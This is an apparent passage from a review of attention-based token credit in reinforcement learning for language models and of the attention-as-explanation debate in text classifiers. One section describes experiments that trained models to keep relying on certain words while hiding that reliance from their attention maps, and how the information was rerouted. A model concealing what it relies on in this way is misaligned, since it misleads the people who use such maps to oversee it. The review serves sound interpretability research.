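| Combined | 63.1 | 39.2 | 43.2 | 47.3 |

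Scaling random tokens made almost no difference in mathematics, so the gains there seem to depend on which tokens the method selects. It made more difference in puzzles. On ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, it raised accuracy by 5.4 points, from 83.9% to 89.3%, which is more than half of the combined scheme's 9.6-point gain.

The tables give one score per method, with no range across repeated training runs. Li and colleagues tested Countdown on 512 puzzles, so each score has a sampling error of about 2.2 points. The 2.7-point lead of attended tokens over high-entropy tokens could easily be chance. The combined scheme's 10.5-point gain over GRPO is much too large for sampling error alone.

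They also scaled the 40% of tokens with the lowest FAI. The 8B model's mathematics average fell to 33.1, compared with 42.1 when they scaled the top 40%. Most of this gap comes from the harm of scaling the bottom tokens, which put the model 6.5 points below the random control, while scaling the top tokens put it 2.5 points above. FAI is therefore useful for choosing which tokens to emphasise, but most clearly for identifying which ones to avoid.

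Small changes to the measure remove the gain. With the 4B model on mathematics, averaging over all heads instead of only the global ones lowered the score from 38.2 to 36.7, below plain GRPO. Including attention from the nearest ten tokens lowered it to 34.8. The combined scheme also fell below GRPO when it took its weights from the early layers, the late layers or all layers. The results therefore support one selection of heads, layers and distances, and don't show that attended tokens deserve more credit in general. Li and colleagues compared these options on the same benchmarks used for the main results, so the gains would probably be somewhat smaller on new problems.

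### Replacing highly attended tokens

Li and colleagues also tested whether highly attended tokens influence the text that follows. On 70 school mathematics problems, they replaced a token with each of the model's most likely candidates for that position and had the model continue. They measured the overlap between the old and new continuations as the number of content words that appeared in both, divided by the number that appeared in either. The overlap averaged 0.534 after changes to high-FAI tokens and 0.631 after changes to low-FAI tokens. It was lower for the high-FAI tokens in 87% of trials.

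The original response to one problem begins "To determine how much Terry spends on yogurt over 30 days". Replacing "much", which has a high FAI, with "many" led the model to count packs instead of working out the price of one yogurt, and the new response had an overlap of 0.383 with the original. Replacing "over", which has a low FAI, with "in" changed nothing else in the response.

Uncertainty might explain part of the difference. When a model gives two words similar probabilities, the second choice often leads to a substantially different continuation, as "how many" does here. The second choice may matter less if the model is nearly certain of the first, because it may be a synonym or an odd word after which the text soon returns to its original course. If the model also tends to be uncertain at highly attended tokens, replacing them would change more of the text even if attention had nothing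 to do with it.

In Li and colleagues' data, attention and uncertainty appear to overlap somewhat. The average entropy was 0.36 at preplan peaks and 0.24 over all tokens, and anchors tend to occur at or just after those peaks. In eight worked examples, between 19% and 33% of FAI peaks fell exactly on an entropy peak, and more were one position away. Li and colleagues don't report how much overlap chance would produce or the uncertainty at the positions they changed, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to uncertainty.

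A better control would pair each highly attended token with a little-attended one at a similar point in the response, where the model was equally uncertain. The replacements should also have similar probabilities. If the gap remained, uncertainty could not explain it.

*Beyond the Opening* (2026) tests influence more cleanly, though only for the first token of a response. It changes this token, for instance from "First" to "Alright", keeps the text after it fixed, and measures how much the model's prediction changes at each later position. Positions with larger changes also put more attention on the first token. This is evidence that attention and influence correlate on average, but the first token often acts as an attention sink, so the result may not hold for other tokens.

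### FlowTracer

A token can get a lot of attention from text that contributes nothing to the answer. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), some of whom also wrote the FAI paper, try to correct for this in *How Does Reasoning Flow?* with a method called FlowTracer. It treats the tokens as points in a graph and draws an arrow from each token i to every later token k. The arrow's strength Wᵢₖ is the attention that k puts on i, averaged over all heads in the middle third of the layers.

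Suppose token 1 is the question, tokens 2 and 3 are reasoning, and token 4 is the answer. To keep the example simple, we assume that no token attends to itself.

| Token | Attention to token 1 | Attention to token 2 | Attention to token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | – | – |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 | – |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

FlowTracer first works backwards to calculate how much of each token's influence reaches the answer. It sets h = 1 for the answer and uses

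h(i) = Σₖ Wᵢₖ h(k)

for every other token, where the sum runs over later tokens:

- h(3) = 0.20 × 1 = 0.20
- h(2) = 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.15
- h(1) = 1.00 × 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.00

It then reweights each arrow by how well its destination connects to the answer:

W′ᵢₖ = Wᵢₖ h(k) / h(i).

The weights on the arrows leaving each token now sum to one. Token 1 sends 0.15 of its influence to token 2, 0.10 to token 3 and 0.75 directly to the answer. Token 2 sends 0.10/0.15, or two thirds, to token 3 and the remaining third to the answer. Token 3 sends all of its influence to the answer.

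Finally, FlowTracer sends one unit of flow out from the question. Token 2 gets 0.15, and token 3 gets 0.20, made up of 0.10 directly and 0.15 × 2/3 = 0.10 through token 2. Average attention from later tokens would rank token 2 first, with (0.50 + 0.05)/2 = 0.275 against 0.20 for token 3. FlowTracer reverses the order because most of the attention on token 2 comes from token 3, which receives little attention from the answer.

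The calculation still uses only attention weights, so it leaves out the value vectors and the residual connections. It also averages the layers, which hides their order, so some of its paths may not exist in the network. Information can travel from token 2 to token 3 and then to the answer only if the second move happens in a later layer than the first.

### FlowTracer in training

In training, FlowTracer multiplies the advantages of the 40% of tokens with the most flow by 1.5.

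| Task | GRPO | Li and colleagues' combined scheme | FlowTracer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 52.6 | 63.1 | 63.2 |
| Mathematics, 4B | 37.1 | 39.2 | 39.4 |
| Mathematics, 8B | 39.4 | 43.2 | 43.4 |
| Mathematics, 4B, long responses | 44.8 | 47.3 | 48.6 |

FlowTracer clearly improves on GRPO, but except on long responses, tracing paths to the answer adds only 0.1 or 0.2 points over Li and colleagues' combined scheme. Dong and colleagues don't make this comparison. Their attention baseline's scores match those of Li and colleagues' simpler schemes, which use anchors or preplan tokens alone.

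Both papers report the same GRPO scores and most of the same random-token scores, so FlowTracer is not an independent replication. The Countdown figures match even though one paper describes a test set of 512 puzzles and the other describes one of 5,000.

Flow also works only as a rough ranking. When Dong and colleagues scaled each token's advantage by its raw flow, the 4B model's mathematics average fell to 28.7, far below GRPO. Doubling the advantages of the top 40% of tokens, instead of multiplying them by 1.5, gave 33.3. They explain that a few tokens carry most of the flow, which makes training with raw flow unstable. This also means that raw flow can't measure how much credit each token deserves.

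Most of the gain came from tokens that look unimportant. Punctuation, line breaks, mathematical operators and repeated variable names tend to have high flow, while ordinary nouns and verbs tend to have low flow. Dong and colleagues applied the method separately to structural markers, such as punctuation, and to content tokens. Applying it only to the structural markers raised the 4B model's average from 37.1 to 38.8, while applying it only to the content tokens raised it to 37.6.

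A full stop can matter to the model without being an important choice, because its vector may hold information about the whole sentence before it. Credit given to the full stop during training changes the probability of writing it. If the sentence contained a crucial result, the model would need the information stored in the full stop's vector, but the tokens that stated the result would deserve the credit.

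### Masking the tokens with the most flow

Dong and colleagues also tested whether high-flow tokens influence the answer. They cut off responses to 500 school mathematics problems at random points and selected 20% of the tokens before each cut. They blocked attention to those tokens and had the model write the rest of each response again.

| Masked tokens | Answer changed | Correctness reversed |
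|---|---|---|
| Highest flow | 45.9% | 14.9% |
| Random | 29.5% | 4.5% |
| Lowest flow | 14.9% | 0.5% |

The differences are large, and they show that later text depends on the high-flow positions. But they are partly a product of the design, because masking high-flow tokens disturbs the network more even if nothing about their content is special. A token usually has high flow because later tokens attend to it strongly, and masking removes that attention. The softmax then redistributes the lost weight among the remaining tokens. If a head had 60% of its weight on the masked tokens, every other weight is multiplied by 2.5, compared with about 1.11 if it had 10% there.

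Attention sinks make this worse, because punctuation and line breaks often have high flow and can also be sinks. In one of Dong and colleagues' examples, the model became repetitive and confused after the masking. It may have lost a crucial intermediate result, or the masking may have damaged its general ability to write.

A matched control would mask tokens that receive as much total attention as the high-flow tokens but have little flow to the answer. Such tokens can exist because flow and received attention can differ, as in the four-token example. They should also match the high-flow tokens in type and approximate position. If masking the high-flow tokens still changed more answers, the route to the answer would matter as well as the amount of attention. Another option is to replace the value vectors with average ones, which removes the information without changing the attention weights.

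The experiment also needs a baseline with no masking. Rewriting the end of a response can change its answer by chance, and Dong and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Some or all of the 14.9% for low-flow tokens may come from rewriting alone.

### Steering the text and earning the reward

A token can change everything that follows it without changing the reward. When Li and colleagues replaced "much" with "many" in the yogurt problem, the model produced a different solution, but both solutions reached the correct answer of 75 dollars. Compared with "many", "much" therefore gets no credit in that pair of responses. When they replaced "much" with "long", the model calculated how many days of yogurt 50 dollars would buy and got the wrong answer. Compared with "long", "much" gets the full reward of 1 as credit, although its FAI is the same in both comparisons.

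The masking results show a similar gap between changed answers and changed rewards. Each problem has one correct number, so if masking changes an answer without changing whether it is correct, both the old and new answers are wrong and the reward stays the same. This seems to account for 31 of the 45.9 percentage points for high-flow tokens.

Masking a token also doesn't measure its credit, because writing a token and then masking it isn't an action the model can take. Replacing a token does correspond to an action the model could have taken, but Li and colleagues compared words instead of rewards, so their test doesn't measure credit either.

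Neither method measures whether an influential token helped or hurt, a criticism that *EP-GRPO* (2026) makes of token weighting methods in general. Suppose a response correctly calculates that a man eats 60 yogurts, refers to that number throughout, and then makes an arithmetic mistake in the last line. The number 60 may well be an anchor, in which case Li and colleagues' method would penalise it 1.5 times as much as an ordinary token, even though it was right. They acknowledge that their method does not assess whether individual steps are correct, and they do not treat attention maps as complete causal explanations of reasoning.

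### Later tests and rival signals

*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8B model with larger advantages first for tokens that concentrate their attention on a few earlier positions, and later for tokens that spread it widely. Over three runs, the mathematics average was 37.15 ± 0.77, compared with 34.39 ± 0.47 for ordinary training. With variation of this size, a gain of about one point, such as FAI's on the 4B model, would be hard to distinguish from chance.

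The reverse order, with widely spread attention first, gave almost the same average, 36.85. The two schedules probably can't both be giving the most credit to the tokens that deserve it. In another experiment, they trained on a random 20% of tokens and still reached 97.8% of the score they got from training on all of them. Training evidently works even with very crude choices of tokens, so a gain in accuracy is weak evidence that a method assigned credit correctly. They also advise against treating their measure as a score of token importance.

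Attention may be better suited to matching parts of a response with separate rewards. In *AnchorCredit*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a model to reason about a product and then predict its weight, its dimensions and whether it folds. A checker scored each prediction separately. The method compares how much each prediction attends to each sentence of reasoning, and usually gives the sentence the advantage of the prediction that attends to it most. Anything that draws equal attention from all three predictions, such as a full stop, cancels out in this comparison.

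In the main test, the average error in predicted weight fell from 30.9% with GRPO to 25.1%. Over three training runs per method, it fell from 28.4% to 26.1%, a gain less than half as large. Another language model labeled which predictions each sentence concerned, and the attention scores agreed with these labels better than keyword matching did. But the labels depend on what the sentences appear to be about, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard this comparison tests plausibility.

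Other researchers assign token credit without using attention. Shan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Own Solutions*, show the model its own correct solutions and measure how much its prediction of each token shifts. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and *SAEPO* (2026) uses features that a second network extracts from the model's internal vectors. Lafuente-Mercado (2026), in *ARCA*, warns that signals based on output probabilities can become uninformative under LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that makes only limited changes to a model. A comparison that uses LoRA may therefore underrate these signals.

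These methods differ on whether influential tokens should get more credit. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026) estimates how sensitive the outcome is to each token and gives smaller weights to tokens with higher sensitivity, while Li and colleagues and FlowTracer give larger weights to the tokens they identify as influential.

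## Comparing and replacing attention weights in text classifiers

Methods that turn attention weights into credit assume that a model relied on the steps or tokens with large weights. Researchers have examined this assumption most closely in text classifiers, in a dispute that began in 2019.

Most of these classifiers had the same simple design. An LSTM reads the text in both directions and produces a vector for each word. One attention layer takes a weighted average of these vectors, and a linear layer turns the average into a prediction. There is only one attention head, so each word has a single weight, and no residual connections let information bypass the attention layer. But the LSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer averages their vectors.

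Papers at the time often highlighted the words with the largest attention weights and presented them as the reasons for a prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if such explanations are faithful, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should produce different predictions. They tested both conditions on classifying film reviews, tweets, news articles, newsgroup posts and hospital discharge summaries, as well as on answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

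### Agreement with other measures

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with two other measures. One is how much the output changes when each word is deleted in turn. The other is the gradient of the output with respect to each word, with the attention weights held fixed. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two measures rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. At a τ of 0.4, for instance, the measures agree on 70% of pairs.

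The table shows the average τ between attention and each measure. Ranges cover the two classes in a task. The last column is for a simpler model that processes each word separately, without an LSTM.

| Task | Gradient, LSTM | Deletion, LSTM | Gradient, no LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (SST) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.33–0.34 | 0.69 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
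| Baseball or hockey posts | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Type of anaemia | 0.42–0.43 | 0.42–0.44 | 0.81 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Agreement was weak with the LSTM and much better without it, which suggests that the mixing of words causes much of the trouble.

However, Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally. A discharge summary in these tests has about 2,000 words, most of them irrelevant, and the order of the irrelevant words is mostly noise. Jain and Wallace acknowledged this but replied that noise should also have lowered the agreement between deletion and gradients, yet those two measures generally agreed with each other much better than either did with attention.

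*Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues, 2020) used Pearson correlation instead, which depends mostly on the few words with large scores. In a similar LSTM classifier for the baseball and hockey posts, the correlation between attention and gradients was 0.72, although Jain and Wallace's τ was only about 0.1. The correlation was 0.80 for long film reviews, but only 0.19 for judging whether two questions meant the same thing. In some tasks, attention and gradients probably agree on the most important words and disagree mainly about the rest. That would be enough to find one or two decisive steps in an episode.

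Low agreement between measures doesn't show which one is wrong. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) notes that the comparison assumes one of the measures is nearly ideal. It cites work by Neely and colleagues in which a range of attribution methods correlated little with one another.

### Shuffled and adversarial weights

For their second test, Jain and Wallace kept the word vectors fixed and changed the attention weights. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. In one negative film review, the model put a large weight on "waste" and gave the review a 0.01 probability of being positive. Shuffling the weights changed that probability by a median of 0.006. The output also changed little for many other texts, even when one word had most of the weight.

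However, a probability near zero changes little even when the score the model converts into that probability shifts noticeably. Going from 0.01 to 0.016 takes a shift of about 0.5 in the score, and the same shift would move a probability of 0.5 to about 0.62. Tutek and Šnajder later shuffled the weights in similar models and measured the effect on F1, which combines precision and recall. F1 fell substantially on longer texts, by 13 to 23 points for long reviews and 14 to 37 for the baseball and hockey posts, compared with about 4 to 7 points for short reviews and news items.

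Jain and Wallace then searched for adversarial weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical weights and about 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, they found weights whose divergence from the originals was close to that maximum. In the hostile review, the adversarial weights moved the emphasis from "waste" to "was", and the prediction stayed at 0.01.

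Discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions a great deal, and it was hard to find very different weights that gave the same output. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words identify patients with diabetes, while no such words identify patients without it, so the prediction for a patient with diabetes changes sharply if the weight moves elsewhere.

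### Why the weights often made little difference

Tutek and Šnajder explain the robustness with a short calculation. Let hᵢ be the vector for word i, and let w and b be the parameters of the final linear layer. Because the weights sum to one, the score before it becomes a probability is

w · Σᵢ αᵢhᵢ + b = Σᵢ αᵢ(w · hᵢ + b).

The term in brackets is the score the model would give if all the attention were on word i. If that score is 3 for every word, the prediction is 3 whatever the attention weights are.

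Their LSTM classifiers were often close to this situation. On news articles, the vector of a single word gave the predicted class an average probability of about 0.87, so even neutral words supported the prediction. The LSTM had spread information about the class across the whole text. Moving attention from "waste" to "was" doesn't change the prediction if the vector at "was" already contains the review's opinion of the film.

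Mohankumar and colleagues found the same pattern in the directions of the vectors. They measured conicity, the average cosine between each word's vector and the mean of all the vectors in the text. Conicity ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 for ordinary LSTMs, but from 0.02 to 0.30 for vectors pointing in random directions. In their tests on Yelp reviews, 28.6% of the attention went to punctuation, which made up 11% of the tokens.

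When this happens, the criticism of attention maps is correct, because the map shows differences between words but the rest of the model barely uses those differences. But this happens because the vectors are similar, and a researcher can measure that similarity before trusting a map.

### Removing words until the decision changes

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker claim, that the weights identify the vectors that matter to the layers after attention, regardless of which words those vectors represent. They set chosen weights to zero, rescaled the others to sum to one, and checked whether the predicted class changed. The classifiers predicted the topics of questions and the star ratings of reviews.

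Removing the vector with the largest attention weight nearly always changed the output more than removing a random one. When it didn't, the two vectors usually had similar weights. But for 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the predicted class in models that attend to whole sentences.

They therefore removed vectors one after another until the class changed, and compared orders of removal by how few removals each needed. Ranking by attention weight usually needed fewer than a random order, but ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight often needed far fewer. In every model with an LSTM-like or convolutional encoder, the texts on which the gradient ranking needed fewer removals than the attention ranking outnumbered those on which it needed more by at least 1.6 to 1. Ranking by the product of the gradient and the weight was often slightly better than ranking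 by the gradient alone.

The earlier three-step example shows why removing steps in order of gradient can change a prediction with fewer removals than removing them in order of attention. The weights are 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, the values are 0.1, 2.0 and −4.0, and the output is 0.37. Suppose the model predicts success whenever the output is above zero. Removing the first step, which has the most attention, raises the output to 1.00, so the prediction changes only after the second step is removed too. The gradient of the output with respect to a weight is the step's value, so the gradient ranking removes the second step first. This lowers the output to −0.17 and changes the prediction.

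As with Jain and Wallace, the results depended heavily on the encoder. With recurrent encoders, the decision often did not change until most of the text had been removed. With convolutional encoders, which mix only neighbouring words, the decision changed sooner. Without any encoder, it changed after far fewer removals, and attention weights generally ranked the words about as well as gradients did, or better.

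A change of class is a strict criterion. If a text repeats its message, its predicted class can stay the same after many removals, even if the ranking is good. But this affects every ranking, so it doesn't explain why ranking by gradients gave smaller sets. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention is a noisy predictor of importance, which fits their results better than the blunter claim in Jain and Wallace's title, "Attention is not Explanation".

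### Whether a model needs its attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied to Jain and Wallace with several tests. They first compared LSTM classifiers that learned their attention weights with classifiers trained with equal weights on all words. Equal weights lowered F1 by 0.07 on the diabetes task, 0.04 on anaemia and 0.02 on long film reviews. On short reviews and the two news tasks, the drop was below 0.01. They dropped the news tasks, arguing that attention can't explain a prediction that doesn't need it. *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) makes a similar argument about attention layers that a researcher could replace.

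This comparison shows whether a task needs attention, but a model can rely on attention even if another model could do the task without it. When Tutek and Šnajder replaced the learned weights with equal ones after training, F1 on the baseball and hockey posts fell by 10 points with one kind of attention and 35 with another. Wiegreffe and Pinter's model for the same task lost less than one point when it was trained with equal weights from the start. Changing the weights in a trained reward predictor, without retraining it, is therefore a better test of whether that predictor uses its attention.

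Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. On short reviews, the models had similar attention weights. On summaries of patients without diabetes, the weights varied widely between models, which makes the large differences in Jain and Wallace's search less surprising. But this variation doesn't show that the weights explain the models' predictions. The models may have relied on different words, or the weights may have mattered little in all of them, and comparing the weights alone can't show which.

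### Testing the weights in a second model

Next, Wiegreffe and Pinter checked whether the attention weights contain useful information about the words. They trained a second, simple model that processes each word on its own and averages the results using fixed weights from outside the model. The table gives its F1 score with each set of weights.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short reviews | Long reviews |
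|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the second model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the LSTM model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights worked better than those the second model learned, so the LSTM's weights were not arbitrary. On short reviews, though, they were only 0.012 better than equal weights.

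Weights can be useful without being faithful. The LSTM processes the whole text before it sets the weights, so the weights can carry information about its prediction. If the LSTM classifies a mixed review as negative from context and then puts its attention on "bad", the second model will also tend to answer "negative", even if the word "bad" played no part in the LSTM's prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg's hypothetical highlighting system helps its users in much the same way.

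### Adversaries trained as whole models

Wiegreffe and Pinter mainly objected that Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them. Jain and Wallace chose new weights for each text separately, and no model had produced those weights. Bhardwaj and colleagues similarly argued that alternative weights should be ones a head could compute.

So Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete adversarial models. The training loss rewarded an adversary for matching the original model's predictions and for using different attention weights:

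loss = difference in predictions − λ × difference in weights.

A larger λ pushes the weights further apart. Some adversaries had F1 scores about equal to the originals' and average divergences from 0.41 to 0.51, out of a maximum of 0.69. Their weights were less extreme than those from the search on single texts. On short reviews, the weights could differ almost without limit with little effect on the predictions.

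The last row of the second-model table is the main evidence that these alternatives are inferior. But the adversaries in that test were more extreme, with average divergences of 0.58 to 0.65, and the diabetes adversary's own F1 had dropped to 0.69 from about 0.78. The test also penalizes a model that stores the meaning of a sentence at the position of an unimportant word. Its weights may correctly show which vectors it uses, but they don't help a second model that has only the word itself.

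An adversary with different weights also doesn't prove that the original weights are unfaithful, because it is another network and may reach the same answers in another way. But it does show that good predictions don't guarantee a good attention map, so a researcher who trains a reward predictor to high accuracy still has to test its attention weights.

### Whether an explanation must be unique

These experiments reflected a disagreement about whether an explanation has to be unique. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention to "waste" and attention to "was" both give the same prediction, neither can be called the reason for it. Wiegreffe and Pinter answered that attention provides an explanation, though not necessarily the only one. The model used one particular set of weights, and that explanation isn't false just because other sets would have produced the same prediction.

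They have a good point when a text contains several sufficient reasons, as in Naim and Asher's example of a film review with several favourable passages. Attention to any one of those passages would be correct but incomplete. Jain and Wallace allowed for this case, though they thought a model should highlight all the plausible reasons.

The case of "was" is different because the word adds nothing by itself. The prediction stays the same only because the LSTM has copied the verdict to that position. Deleting words from the text can distinguish the two cases. In the review with several favourable passages, deleting all of them changes the prediction, although deleting any one may not. Deleting "was", alone or with other neutral words, should not change the prediction.

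Uniqueness is therefore the wrong requirement for an explanation. It isn't sufficient either, because a head might be able to produce its output with only one set of weights and still put most of its weight on a step with a value of zero.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also use a looser definition of explanation, under which a plausible account is enough even if it isn't faithful. Alternative weights are no objection under that definition, but Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that only human evaluation could then test the explanation. They also accept that Jain and Wallace's requirement makes sense for anyone who wants to understand how the model connects inputs to outputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) interprets their position as treating attention as one hypothesis to test, which is probably the most useful interpretation.

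Credit allows less freedom than explanation because it is an amount. Suppose an agent picks up a brass key and a steel key, and either one opens the door. "It had the brass key" and "it had the steel key" are both acceptable explanations of the reward, but each pickup has only one correct amount of credit once the comparison is fixed. If the comparison is with leaving only that key behind, each pickup gets zero, because the other key still opens the door. If the comparison averages over the possible sets of keys left behind, each pickup gets one half. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and weights of 0.1 and 0.9 can't both be correct under the same comparison. Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence of attention as one explanation among several therefore doesn't extend to methods that distribute rewards in proportion to the weights.

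### Hiding reliance on chosen words

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models to use certain words while giving them almost no attention. They added a penalty to the ordinary training loss,

−λ log(1 − A),

where A is the total attention on the chosen words. The penalty is zero when A is zero and grows without limit as A approaches one.

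The chosen words were ones that the models needed for high accuracy. In one task, the model had to tell physicians from surgeons by their biographies, using data in which most surgeons were men and most physicians were women. In another, each film review was paired with an unrelated sentence from Wikipedia, and the chosen words were the whole review. The table shows the results for an LSTM classifier with λ = 1. The last column gives the accuracy of a model whose input never included the chosen words.

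| Task and chosen words | Attention on them, before → after | Accuracy, before → after | Accuracy without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation: gender words | 50.3% → under 0.01% | 96.4% → 96.7% | 93.3% |
| Gender: pronouns | 96.8% → under 0.01% | 100% → 100% | 63.3% |
| Sentiment: the review | 77.7% → 0.07% | 76.9% → 61.0% | 49.1% |
| Admission: rank and percentile | 4.9% → under 0.01% | 77.5% → 74.2% | 74.7% |

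The gender task is the clearest case. Without pronouns the model gets 63.3% accuracy, so a model with 100% accuracy must be using them, whatever its attention weights are. In the sentiment task, the LSTM's accuracy fell sharply. BERT's fell only from 90.8% to 90.2%, while the most attention any of its final heads gave the review fell from 96.2% to below 0.01%. In the admissions task, the LSTM ended slightly below the model that never had the ranks and percentiles, so it may have stopped using those words instead of continuing to use them with little attention.

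The LSTM's attention weights didn't show its reliance on the pronouns because it passed their information to neighbouring words. When Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining attention on the pronouns to zero, the model still got over 99% of cases right. A simpler model with no encoder couldn't pass information between words, so its pronoun vectors became longer instead. If a weight falls from 0.5 to 0.01 and the vector becomes 50 times as long, their product stays the same. Setting the pronouns' weights to zero reduced this model's accuracy to about 50%.

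Pruthi and colleagues also trained models on tasks where it is known which input each output depends on. In one, the model swaps each pair of neighbouring symbols in a sequence. An ordinary model put 94.5% of its attention on the correct input symbols, while a manipulated model put 0.03% there and still got 99.8% of the output symbols right. In some manipulated models the attention was off by one or two positions, and the workarounds differed between models with different random starting values.

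The models compute these weights themselves, unlike Jain and Wallace's adversarial weights. But the models had to be trained to produce them, so the experiments don't show how often ordinary training produces such a mismatch. The experiments matter most when a developer has a reason to make an attention map look good, or when a training objective acts on the attention weights directly.

### Training more faithful attention

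If similar vectors make the weights uninformative, making the vectors more distinct should help. Mohankumar and colleagues tried two methods. The first removes from each new LSTM vector the part that points in the direction of the earlier ones. The second penalises vectors for pointing the same way by adding their conicity to the training loss.

The penalty reduced conicity by 71% to 93%. In several tasks, removing words in order of attention then changed the decision much sooner, and shuffling the weights changed the output more. Attention to punctuation in Yelp reviews fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. Accuracy usually fell by about a point or two, but on questions about CNN articles it fell from 63.1% to 58.2%. The correlation between attention and gradients rose in nearly every task, but fell slightly in the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another.

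Tutek and Šnajder instead kept each word's LSTM vector close to the word's original vector by penalising the squared distance between them. On long reviews with this penalty, shuffling the attention weights lowered F1 by 43 points, up from 13 without it, while F1 with the learned weights fell only from 88.3 to 87.1. In preliminary tests with three LSTM layers, shuffling lowered F1 by only 21 points, so the penalty may work less well in deeper networks.

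They treat this fragility as a sign of interpretability. It shows that the prediction depends on the weights, but not that the largest weight marks the most important word. In the three-step example, swapping the weights of the first and third steps changes the output from 0.37 to about −2.30, yet the first step has 70% of the weight and the smallest contribution.

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, gave each word in the vocabulary a learned score that does not depend on context. The model multiplies each word's vector by its attention weight and this score, then adds up the results. They tested five encoders, including BERT, by deleting words from the input text.

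The simplest version barely improved rankings based on attention weights alone. With one common kind of attention, the share of words that had to be deleted to change the decision fell from 44% to 39%. Deleting only the word with the most attention changed the decision slightly less often, in 7.3% of texts instead of 8.4%. Rankings that combined weights with gradients improved much more, with the share of deleted words falling from 32% to 17%. This makes sense because a word's contribution now depends on both its weight and the new score, and only the gradient includes that score.

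### From texts to episodes

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) notes that the dispute drew largely on encoder models and classification tasks. How much of the dispute applies to a reward predictor depends on how the predictor represents each step.

SECRET attends to vectors that each describe a single step, so it resembles the classifiers without an encoder, whose attention weights generally ranked words about as well as gradients did. The worst results from the LSTM classifiers therefore don't apply to it directly. They are more relevant to an agent that attends to the stored states of a recurrent network, since each state can summarise everything before it.

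Deep transformers also mix information between words. In Chrysostomou and Aletras's tests, before they added the new word scores, deleting words in order of attention changed the decision after 59% of the words had been removed with BERT and 56% with an LSTM, but after only 41% with a network that processes words separately. This suggests that replacing the LSTM with a transformer doesn't solve the problem, although the weights came from an extra attention layer on top of BERT, so the tests didn't measure BERT's own attention heads.

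Even if the network doesn't mix information across the steps of an episode, the same information can appear in many of the environment's observations. If every observation after the pickup shows the key icon, the vectors for those steps can be as interchangeable as the LSTM's word vectors in a hostile review. A researcher could check for this by measuring how similar the value vectors are and by shuffling the attention weights.

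Reviews also tend to repeat their message, whereas the outcome of a game may depend on one event. The diabetes task resembles such games more closely, because a few words determined the answer and changing the weights on them changed the prediction. This may partly explain why SECRET's weights identified switches so well. A return predictor's output also isn't limited to the range from 0 to 1, so it would show the effect of altered weights more clearly than a confident classifier's output does.

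The role of the value vectors doesn't depend on text or on recurrent networks. In *Warranted Attention*, Yu and Ha (2026) studied it in several kinds of model, including some that predict future events from past ones. They multiplied each item's weighted value by a learned gate between 0.05 and 1, without rescaling the weights to sum to one. In a model that identifies the passages that support the answer to a question, the average gate was 0.89 for supporting passages and about 0.5 for distracting ones.

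They also added a direct path from attended past facts to the predictions of CyGNet, a model that forecasts events. They scored it by the average of one divided by the rank of the correct answer. Without gates, the new path lowered this score on all three datasets, by up to 0.0098. Adding gates recovered most or all of the drop. The differences are small, but they show that information a model attends to can make its predictions worse. In a model with such gates, the attention weight alone also does not accurately measure how much of an item gets through.

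Recent experiments with language models support the same conclusion, but less directly. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined a model instructed not to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the word's mention in the instruction got 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compared five kinds of message meant to change a model's behaviour, with 36 matched cases. The kind that got the most attention had no effect on behaviour, and only one of the other four had any.

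Both experiments averaged attention over heads, so a few important heads could have behaved differently without showing up in the average. In their review of the dispute, Kadem and Zheng recommend using attention maps to form hypotheses about a model and then testing those hypotheses by intervention.

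## Removing and resampling steps in language model reasoning

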